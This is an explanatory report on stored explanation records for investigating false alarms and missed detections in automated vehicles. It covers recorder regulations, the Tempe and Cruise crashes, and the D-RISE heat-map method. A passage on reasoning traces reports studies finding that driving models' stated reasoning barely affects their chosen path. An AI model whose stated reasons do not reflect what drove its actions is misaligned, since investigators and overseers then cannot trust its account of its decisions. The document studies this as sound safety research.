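# Using stored explanation records to investigate false alarms and missed detections in automated driving

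## What is an explanation record, and how does it differ from an ordinary vehicle log?

An explanation record is stored data that indicates why a model in an automated vehicle produced a particular output, kept together with that output, the input and the model version. Investigators use it mainly to study false alarms and missed detections. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection or alert for a hazard that was not there. A missed detection is a failure to report a real object or hazard. After either failure, an ordinary vehicle log usually shows what the software reported and when, but it cannot show what in the scene or the model led to that report.

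The word "explanation" has a wider meaning in the research literature. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define it as any intelligible piece of information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome, which would include a sentence on a passenger's screen. An explanation record is narrower because it belongs to one output of one model and is read by engineers and investigators. It is also more of an idea than a practice. In 2021 Omeiza and colleagues called "explainable" event data recorders very much under-explored. Three years later, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, were still arguing for a stored history that pairs each action with its explanation. They made their case with the "Molly problem", a thought experiment in which an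 empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Traditional, modular driving software runs in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the surroundings many times a second. A detector finds objects in the data and gives each one a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames, so that thirty boxes become one person walking at a certain speed. The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking. An alert is any output by which the system reports or acts on a hazard, such as an obstacle warning, a braking request or a request that a human take over.

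Things can go wrong at every link, and "false positive" and "missed detection" mean something slightly different at each.

| Stage | False positive | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A signal with no object behind it, such as a stray radar echo | A real object that leaves no usable signal, for instance because of glare |
| Detector | A box where no object of that class exists | A real object without a matching box |
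| Tracker | A track that follows nothing real | No track for a real object, or one that ends too early |
| Planner and alert | Braking, a warning or a takeover request for a hazard that is not there | No alert for a real hazard |

An error at one stage does not always affect the next. A tracker that requires detections in several consecutive frames will discard a phantom that appears in only one, and it can also keep tracking a real pedestrian through a frame in which the detector missed her. A planner may also fail to react to an object that the detector found. A finding that "the system missed the cyclist" is therefore incomplete until investigators identify the stage that failed.

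Researchers who score detectors apply a stricter test than the table does. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) explains that a detection counts as correct only if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough, typically with an "intersection over union" of at least 0.5. That figure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a "pedestrian" box sits so far to one side of a real pedestrian that the figure is only 0.4. The box counts as a false positive and, if no other box fits better, the pedestrian also counts as a missed detection, even though a car that braked for that box would have done the right thing. The test also requires a true box, which somebody has to draw. Benchmark datasets include these boxes, but the recording of an incident does not, so an investigator first has to decide what was really on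 the road.

Some vehicles lack this chain. Atakishiyev and colleagues contrast it with end-to-end driving, in which a single learned model maps sensor data directly to control commands. They say the modular design is easier to trace and debug. An end-to-end model may have no detector output to log, which leaves an investigator with only the images and the braking.

### What a log holds and what it leaves open

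Evidence about an incident includes what the sensors captured, what the software output, and why it produced that output. Ordinary logs hold sensor data and outputs, often only in part, while an explanation record adds the reasons for the outputs. Omeiza and colleagues relay a complaint that existing event data recorders, regardless of legal requirements, store too little to reconstruct a vehicle's behaviour before and after an accident.

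An invented incident makes the difference concrete. On a rainy evening an automated car is travelling at 45 km/h along a lit street when it brakes hard for a "pedestrian". The video shows an empty lane with the light of a shop sign reflected in the wet asphalt, a striped crossing just beyond it and a bollard at the kerb. Nobody is in the road or near it. The car's detector works from camera images alone, at ten frames a second, and reports any object that scores at least 0.5. The log contains these entries:

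| Time (seconds) | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Detector: pedestrian, confidence 0.62, 22 m ahead |
| 0.1 | Detector: pedestrian, confidence 0.74 |
| 0.2 | Detector: pedestrian, confidence 0.81; tracker opens a track |
| 0.3 | Planner requests braking at 6 m/s² |
| 1.3 | Detector: last pedestrian box |
| 1.5 | Tracker closes the track; planner releases the brakes; speed 19 km/h |

Together with the video, this shows that the false positive arose in the detector. The brakes worked, the planner responded correctly to a reported pedestrian about 20 metres ahead, and the tracker had detections from three consecutive frames.

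We still don't know what the detector responded to. The box lies over the reflection, but its position is only the detector's estimate of where a pedestrian stands, and the network that scored the box also used the image around it. The score may have come from the upright shape of the reflection, the bollard, water on the lens, or the stripes of the crossing, if the training images often showed people on crossings. Each of these causes would produce the same log, but each would need a different repair and put the car at risk on different streets.

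### Four kinds of explanation data

A heat map is an image overlay that scores how much each region of the input contributed to one output. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, their guidance for the automotive field, describe the common gradient-based kind, in which a program works back from the model's output through its layers to the input image. For the wet-road incident, such a map might show whether the reflection, the bollard or the crossing contributed most. The map is an estimate made after the detector has produced its output, so the detector never used it, and two methods can produce different maps for the same bounding box. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, regard such methods as generally correlational, meaning that a bright region may accompany an output without having caused it. Some driving models also contain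 attention maps, which are weights over image regions that the model computes and uses. Atakishiyev and colleagues class these separately, as intrinsic explanations. The two kinds of map can look much alike on a screen, so a record has to state which one it holds.

A concept reading is a logged probability, computed inside the model, for a human-readable concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed and ran on a real test vehicle, produces such readings. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) reports that the team inserted the module into the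 middle of an existing learned planner and forced the planner's last part to use the concepts when deciding what to do. The readings are therefore part of the computation. Tomov (2026), writing for his employer, Motional, makes the same claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* and stresses that the readings are not guesses made after the fact.

CW-Net has this status because of its wiring, and a concept reading from another design may not deserve it. Rountree and colleagues warn that a concept can activate alongside an output without being in the causal chain, such as a "passenger pickup" concept that switches on but has no bearing on what the vehicle does. The vocabulary is also limited, because engineers fix it in advance. A planner with no concept for reflections will never log one. In the wet-road incident, it could at most log a high reading for something like "close to pedestrian",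 which would confirm why the planner braked but not explain the detector's mistake.

A reasoning trace is text that a driving model generates to state why it chooses an action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short causal account, and then predicts the car's path for the next six seconds. Each part is conditioned on everything before it, so by design the text is part of the computation. NVIDIA counts human-readable rationales among the advantages. However, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the module that produces the path reads the language model's stored internal state, which covers the images and motion history as well as the text. The path can therefore depend on the images without being influenced by the text.

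Early tests suggest that a driving model's path stays largely the same when its reasoning text changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models on benchmark scenes and found that changing its meaning moved the path only a little, compared with blanking the cameras. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory texts led to nearly identical paths whenever the model still had its images or its motion history. A reasoning trace is therefore a real intermediate product, but its influence on any decision needs to be measured rather than assumed.

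Internal detector data are the intermediate values that a detector computes and normally discards. Miller and colleagues describe the steps for detectors that start from a grid of preset boxes. The detector proposes candidate boxes, adjusts their edges, and scores each one for every class and for "background". It drops candidates that don't reach a minimum score for any class. When several of the remaining boxes of one class overlap heavily, it keeps the most confident and drops the rest. Very few candidates remain at the end. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the detector Faster R-CNN proposes 1,000 regions, and another, RetinaNet, starts from 163,206 boxes.

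These are the detector's own working values, not estimates. They show at which step the detector dropped a candidate, or by what margin one survived, so they are most useful for missed detections, where there is no alert to explain. They do not show which pixels made a score high. At ten frames a second, RetinaNet produces about 1.6 million boxes a second for one camera, so a recorder would have to keep a selection, perhaps only the candidates that came close to the threshold.

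### What a usable record has to contain

An explanation on its own is worth little. For a reviewer to interpret it, and for somebody else to reproduce it, the record needs at least:

- the input frames as the model received them, with any other input such as the car's recent motion
- the output and its scores
- the explanation
- the method that produced the explanation, and its settings
- the exact model version
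- time stamps that put all of this on one clock

The model's input is easy to record incorrectly. Software typically crops or resizes a camera image before the detector reads it, and the compressed video that people watch afterwards is not the same input and may not yield the same score. One still image is also not enough for models that read several cameras at once. Among the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, AutoVLA uses three camera views and the Alpamayo models use four.

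The settings matter because each heat map explains one particular number, such as the "pedestrian" score or the braking request. In the Alpamayo design, the model produces a path by refining random noise step by step, so an exact rerun also needs the random seed. The model version matters because manufacturers update their software, and a heat map from an updated detector may not explain the original detector's output. Time stamps show which moment a map explains. In the wet-road incident, a map of the frame at 1.3 seconds concerns the last pedestrian box, which came one second after the planner had requested braking.

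An engineer can compute a heat map weeks later if the frames and the model version have been kept. The vehicle has to store a reasoning trace at the time, because the model may word it differently on a second run. Official guidance does not yet go into this much detail. Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation from the UK's National Physical Laboratory that automated decisions be explainable and that vehicles store "key data streams" before, during and after an accident. They add that the UK Law Commission consultation paper containing this recommendation gives no comprehensive account of the requirements.

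### Faithful and correct

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, whether or not the output was right. Suppose the heat map for the wet-road incident puts nearly all its weight on the reflection, and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian when an engineer paints the reflection out of the frames and reruns it. The explanation then appears faithful, even though the detection was wrong. Investigators want a faithful explanation of a false alarm because it accurately describes the mistake.

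By Tomov's account, a Motional test vehicle kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed a concept for a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Given how CW-Net is wired, the display accurately described the planner even though it misdescribed the road. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss a similar mismatch. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35-mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read it as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues imagine a dashboard message like "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", which would have misstated the limit but correctly explained why the car sped up.

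Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful cause more trouble. Everyone who watches the wet-road video already suspects the reflection, so they will accept a heat map that highlights it, even if the stripes of the crossing were what raised the score. The engineers would add rainy evenings to the training data, and the car would brake with nobody there at the next striped crossing on a dry afternoon. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense does not catch this error. Yet according to Omeiza and Kunze, researchers in automated driving have mostly assessed explanations with user studies of qualities such as intelligibility, plausibility and trust, and much less often with quantitative tests that check an explanation against the workings of the system.

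## What must automated vehicles record today, and what have investigators learned from it?

Current rules require much less than the record described above, mostly short, time-stamped entries for events such as the automated system switching on, beginning an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. Neither UN Regulation 157 nor EU Regulation 2022/1426, the two main texts on automated driving in force in Europe, requires a vehicle to store the reasons for a model's output. Investigators could explain two serious crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, because the companies had logged far more than these rules require for their own purposes.

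### Crash recorders and automated-driving recorders

A crash event recorder keeps data such as speed, braking and seat-belt use from the few seconds around an impact. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the UN vehicle rules, and its *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the recorder specification for countries that apply them. The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, applies only to vehicles whose manufacturers choose to fit a recorder.

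These devices are meant for crashes that endanger the people inside the vehicle. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of their advice to the UK government, point out that they typically record only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no recording. In Tempe, the car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) and its airbags did not deploy, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's factory-fitted modules still kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data, but most of it duplicated what the driving system had logged.

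The newer device, which UN rules call the data storage system for automated driving, logs what the automated system does. It first became compulsory under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The regulation limits automated lane keeping to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the text carried by MarkLines, an automotive data service, the lane keeping system may become active only if the data storage is working. The storage must log events such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency also asks manufacturers, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, how investigators can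 download the data and how long the vehicle keeps them.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, it lists seventeen occurrences that the vehicle must record. They include:

- activation and deactivation of the automated system
- requests to and from a remote operator
- the start and end of an emergency operation
- a detected collision
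- a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop
- failures of the system or the vehicle
- lane changes, but only shortly before certain more serious events

For each occurrence, the vehicle stores the event type, date, GPS position, time to within one second, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The regulation recommends room for 2,500 time stamps to cover six months of use, or about fourteen a day. The European Commission has since revised the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

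The "reason" field is the closest item in the list to an explanation. A manufacturer could enter "obstacle ahead" or "sensor fault", and either would help an investigator find the part of the system to examine. The regulation does not require a record of what in the image made the detector report an obstacle. It does require a general explanation of the system when a manufacturer applies for approval. The documents must list every input and sensed variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour, but the manufacturer need not explain a particular output after an incident.

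EU law would require a recorder to store very little about the wet-road incident, and less than the example log contained. The planner requested braking at 6 m/s², and UN Regulation 157 classes any demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. If the manufacturer uses the same threshold for an "emergency operation", the recorder stores one entry for the start of the braking and one for the end, with a location, a software version and perhaps "obstacle ahead". The timestamps may be off by a second, although the event lasted only a second and a half. Without confidence scores, a bounding box or a track, an investigator could not tell whether the detector or some other part of the system had produced the phantom.

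Missed detections leave even less of a record. A system cannot flag an object it has not detected, and none of the seventeen occurrences covers a real object that the system failed to report. If an automated car narrowly misses a cyclist it never detected, it has nothing to record. If it hits the cyclist and detects the impact, it records a "detected collision".

### The UN regulation that is not yet in force

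A new UN regulation would considerably widen what automated vehicles must record. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls it the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

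The vote did not make the regulation binding. A notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will probably be numbered 185, though the notice still shows that number in square brackets. The forum also adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Canadian law firm Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its own safety standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

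Chen and Hynd describe an approach in which the recorder would keep its event flags and add continuous data whenever something triggers a fuller recording. They worked with collision investigators to sort the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", and weighed each item against the burden on manufacturers. The continuous data should let investigators answer two questions, "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" Chen and Hynd do not list why a model responded as it did among these questions.

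Camera images are the largest addition. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, makes them mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Object records are harder to specify. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on how to record "detected objects", and the drafters amended the data-recording specifications again before the June vote. An object list would let an investigator see whether the detector had reported a pedestrian, but because it would contain only outputs, it would not explain why the detector had reported a reflection as an object.

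The recorder's purpose explains much of this. The UN working group decided that it should monitor safety performance and show when the automated system was in control, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The group accepted that others might use the data to settle liability, but this was not the primary aim. Flags and object lists serve these purposes well enough, but the purposes did not include diagnosing a neural network.

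Mandatory images will help investigators, but they can also mislead them. In the Tempe recordings the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, so somebody with only the video might have concluded that no driver could have seen her in time. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour judged that people could see considerably better there than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the impact site.

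Engineers can also follow a voluntary specification, SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which sets out common definitions and a minimum set of data to record. The basic reason it gives for such a logger is that, in a car without a human driver, the automated system may be the only source of first-hand information about a collision.

### What companies must report

Reporting requirements, which are separate from recording requirements, determine how much outsiders learn about a crash. In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA has required crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or an assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was active in the 30 seconds before the impact. The report includes a written narrative and circumstances such as place, speed and damage.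 The order does not require an explanation of any model's output.

NHTSA publishes these reports but leaves out the narrative if the company claims that it contains confidential business information. Tesla made this claim for its robotaxi crashes in Austin through 2025, while Waymo's narratives were public. Without the narrative, outside researchers studying false alarms and missed detections can learn that a car in automated mode hit a fixed object at low speed, but not whether the company thinks the car failed to detect it.

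Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, without assigning blame. It leaves most of the detail on data to secondary legislation, which the government was still finalising when Chen and Hynd wrote in May 2025. They expected a tested data specification to be essential before deployment. One use of the recorded data is to establish who was driving. If the record confirms that the automated system was in control, liability falls on the company that holds the authorisation, not the person in the driver's seat.

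China has a mandatory national standard for the recorder, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. It covers the state of the vehicle and the driving system, the surroundings, and the driver's actions. Like its UN and EU counterparts, it requires the recording of events and states.

The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and Article 73 requires their providers to report serious incidents, but neither applies directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which are listed in Section B of Annex I, from nearly all of the Act. The logging duty could still reach vehicles indirectly, because Article 109 requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety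 components. Those requirements include Article 12 but not Article 73. Incident reporting is instead covered by vehicle law, since Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to run a system for in-service reporting. Even if Article 12 applied in full, it would require a log of events, which automated vehicles already keep.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the NTSB its data for the entire 39-minute drive on public roads and a playback of what the sensors had registered. Investigators used both to reconstruct how the system had classified the woman.

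| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
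| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None logged | None logged | Operator takes the wheel |

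The sensors detected her in good time, when she was more than 100 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact. The trouble began with how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's earlier positions with a "goal" typical of its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Each time an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. An object classed as "other" also had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

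The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the system changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no past movement. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would continue straight ahead in the left lane, parallel to the car. It never predicted that she would walk into the car's path, and detected the danger only once she was in it.

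By then 1.2 seconds remained, too little time to stop within Uber's own limits. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have allowed the car to stop in time. Based on the logged speeds, the car was then a little under 50 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped within the same limits in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

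The system then delayed braking for another second. When it detected an emergency, it entered what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because it was worried about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently when there was no hazard. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within the limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown a fifth of a second before the car hit her.

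Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to twenty variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the system would have performed.

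The log ruled out a simple missed detection, since the system had tracked an object continuously up to the crash. It also showed the reset at each change of label and the length of the pause before braking. Uber had deliberately written both into the software, and engineers could read about them in its design. A heat map would have added nothing about either, or about the NTSB's probable cause, which was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. The NTSB also named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors.

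The log does not show why the classification kept changing. The NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the system's design did not allow for jaywalkers. But the NTSB also writes in its description of path prediction that the software could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, and might even predict a crossing from their movement if their classification stayed the same. Possible causes of the changes include the bicycle dominating the lidar returns and the software taking the road layout into account when it assigned a class.

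An explanation record could have helped to decide between these causes. Even the class scores for each frame would have shown whether "pedestrian" had been a close second or had never scored near the top. Uber fixed the most dangerous part of the problem without knowing the cause. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, which helps whatever the reason for the change. It also allowed the car to brake as hard as permitted when it can no longer avoid a collision. The cause still matters for other people who push bicycles, because a detector that cannot settle on a class for them may fail again in another way.

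Explanation records might have been more useful to Uber before the crash than to the NTSB after it. Uber's false-alarm problem was serious enough that it added a pause before every emergency stop, which clearly made the response to a real hazard worse. If its engineers had known what was triggering the false alarms, they might have been able to fix some of the causes and shorten or remove the pause. The NTSB does not make this argument, and its report does not show how much such fixes would have helped.

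### San Francisco, 2023

The second crash involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian about one car length ahead of a driverless Cruise car, throwing her into its path. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then moved off again with her underneath.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on the company's conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to report on the technical causes of the crash. The published version of Exponent's report is 86 pages long and contains redactions (Koopman, 2024).

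Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported. The car registered that the other vehicle had hit her and slowed very slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her itself. Its errors came after the impact. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance publication, reported that the woman fell and that much of her body, though not her legs, was outside the lidar's view. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The car could have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but it had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision.

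The Cruise car's software was designed to pull over after a side collision. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging the pedestrian. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was less reason for it to move, even to pull over.

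The internal log shows that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her. Exponent found no fault in the car's sensors or maintenance. Without the log, an investigator might well have assumed that the camera could not see her because she was under the car.

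As in Tempe, investigators established the order of events and the main errors from the logs. The public accounts don't explain which signals led the software to classify a frontal impact as a side impact, or why it did not track a person after briefly detecting the legs.

An explanation record might have answered both. For the collision, the useful record depends on how the software determines which side of the car has been hit. If it applies fixed rules to acceleration and the positions of nearby objects, the logged inputs and the code already explain the result. If it uses a trained model, the investigator needs to know which inputs most influenced the result. For the legs, internal detector data could show whether the detection fell below a score threshold after a few frames, or whether the tracker discarded it because it matched no plausible standing or walking person. The first fault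 would call for training images of people lying on the road, and the second for a change to the tracker.

The most dangerous step was pulling over. The car's designers had chosen that response to a side collision, and nobody would have needed a heat map to question that choice. A car that has just detected a person being thrown towards it, has hit something and cannot locate the person should stay where it is. Koopman also treats the movement after the crash as a separate safety-engineering problem, and counts the car's poor model of the scene after the impact among the lessons.

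The crash also showed that a regulator may have to depend on the company for data the car has recorded, a problem that no change to the recorder would solve. On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman, as Cruise acknowledged in its own statement. Uber, by contrast, gave the NTSB its data directly, and investigators confirmed that the vehicle's movements matched the data from Volvo's separate modules. Investigators would have to trust the company even more with an explanation record, because outsiders generally cannot recompute a heat map without the company's model.

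Neither the NTSB's reconstruction nor the published accounts of Exponent's findings cite a stored explanation of a model's output. The evidence in both cases was sensor data, classifications, tracks, planned actions and video, which engineers compared with how the software was designed to work.

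## After a false alarm, how can a record show what the model responded to?

An investigator who has the frames the detector received and the exact model version can hide parts of the image and run the detector again. If hiding a region weakens or removes the false detection, the detection depended on that region. A heat map can show how much hiding each region changed the result. Comparing the map with what was on the road suggests why the detector went wrong, but seldom establishes the cause. Researchers tested the methods described here on benchmark images and recorded drives, not in investigations of real incidents.

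### How D-RISE makes a heat map

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced a masking method called D-RISE that needs only a detector's inputs and outputs. To explain one detection, it works as follows:

1. Draw a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and keep or hide each cell at random with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and crop it at a random offset so that the edges fall in a different place each time. This is the mask.
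3. Lay the mask over the image and run the detector on what remains visible.
4. Compare every box the detector now proposes with the original detection, and keep the score of the best match.
5. Repeat this with many masks, usually 5,000, and add the masks together, each weighted by its score.

The match score multiplies three numbers:

s = IoU(L, L′) × cos(P, P′) × O′

L is the original box, L′ is the new one, and IoU is their intersection over union. P and P′ are the lists of class probabilities for the two boxes. Their cosine similarity, P·P′ / (|P| |P′|), is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 if their high probabilities are for different classes. O′ is the new box's objectness, the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind. D-RISE omits this term for detectors that don't produce it. Because the formula multiplies its terms, the new box scores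 low if either its position or its class doesn't match the original box's.

If wᵢ is the best score under mask i, and Mᵢ(x) is 1 where the mask shows pixel x and 0 where it hides it, the heat map is:

H(x) = w₁M₁(x) + w₂M₂(x) + … + w_N M_N(x)

Dividing H(x) by the number of masks that showed the pixel gives the mean score when that pixel was visible, which is easier to interpret than the sum. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) uses the mean for lidar. If every pixel is visible about equally often, the sum and the mean rank the pixels in the same order.

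The detector's software can limit what D-RISE measures. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) applied it to YOLOv8, but had to drop the class term from the formula because YOLOv8's standard interface returns only the top class for each box. Without that term, a masked image still counts as a good match when the detector's label changes from "pedestrian" to "bollard", so the map no longer explains why the detector chose "pedestrian". Explanation records should therefore keep the full list of class scores. They should also keep the candidates below the alert threshold, because otherwise every weak match scores zero.

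### The wet-road incident in four regions

Suppose an engineer takes the wet-road frame at 0.2 seconds, when the tracker opened its track, and divides it into four regions. Region A is the road inside the box, around the reflection, and B is the reflection. C is the background containing the striped crossing, and D is the background containing the bollard. The engineer shows the detector two regions at a time, which requires only six masks.

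With A and B visible, the best match scores 0.80, which could come from an overlap of 0.90, a class similarity of 0.97 and an objectness of 0.92. With A and C visible, the best remaining candidate scores only 0.15, for example from 0.50, 0.60 and 0.50. The full results are:

| Region | Scores of the pairs that include it | Mean when visible |
|---|---|---|
| A, road inside the box | AB 0.80, AC 0.15, AD 0.10 | 0.35 |
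| B, reflection | AB 0.80, BC 0.75, BD 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C, background with crossing | AC 0.15, BC 0.75, CD 0.05 | 0.32 |
| D, background with bollard | AD 0.10, BD 0.70, CD 0.05 | 0.28 |

The score is at least 0.70 whenever the reflection is visible and at most 0.15 whenever it is hidden, so the detection in this frame depended on the reflection. The crossing and the bollard, which were also plausible causes, had little effect on the score.

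The means for A, C and D overstate the importance of these regions. Each appeared once together with the reflection, and that one pair supplies most of its score. Without it, A would average 0.125, C 0.10 and D 0.075. Real heat maps have the same bias, because every part of the image gets some credit from masks that also showed the decisive region. A region's score above zero therefore means little unless it is well above the others.

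One number per region also can't show how regions combine to cause a false alarm. Suppose that in another incident the false alarm occurs only when both the reflection and the crossing are visible, so that BC scores 0.90 and every other pair scores 0. B and C then average 0.30, and A and D average 0. If either one were enough, every pair containing B or C would score 0.90 and only AD would score 0, so B and C would average 0.90, and A and D 0.60. Software commonly stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest, which would make the two heat maps look identical. But covering the crossing would stop the false alarm only in the first case. An engineer can look for the difference if the record keeps the individual scores and the random seed for the masks, not just the coloured picture.

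Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, show that joint effects occur in trained detectors. They put a square marker just outside the object's box in 70% of a detector's training images, and the detector learned to rely on both. For one detected aeroplane, D-RISE highlighted only the marker, while their own method, VX-CODE, identified both the aeroplane and the marker. VX-CODE starts from a blank image and repeatedly adds the patches that raise the match score most. It can also add patches in pairs, but this took 768 seconds per detection, or 96 with two shortcuts.

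### Comparing the map with the scene

The investigator has to establish what was actually on the road from other sensors, earlier and later frames, or a site visit, preferably before opening the explanation map. Someone who has already seen the map highlight a reflection will find it hard to assess the rest of the street impartially.

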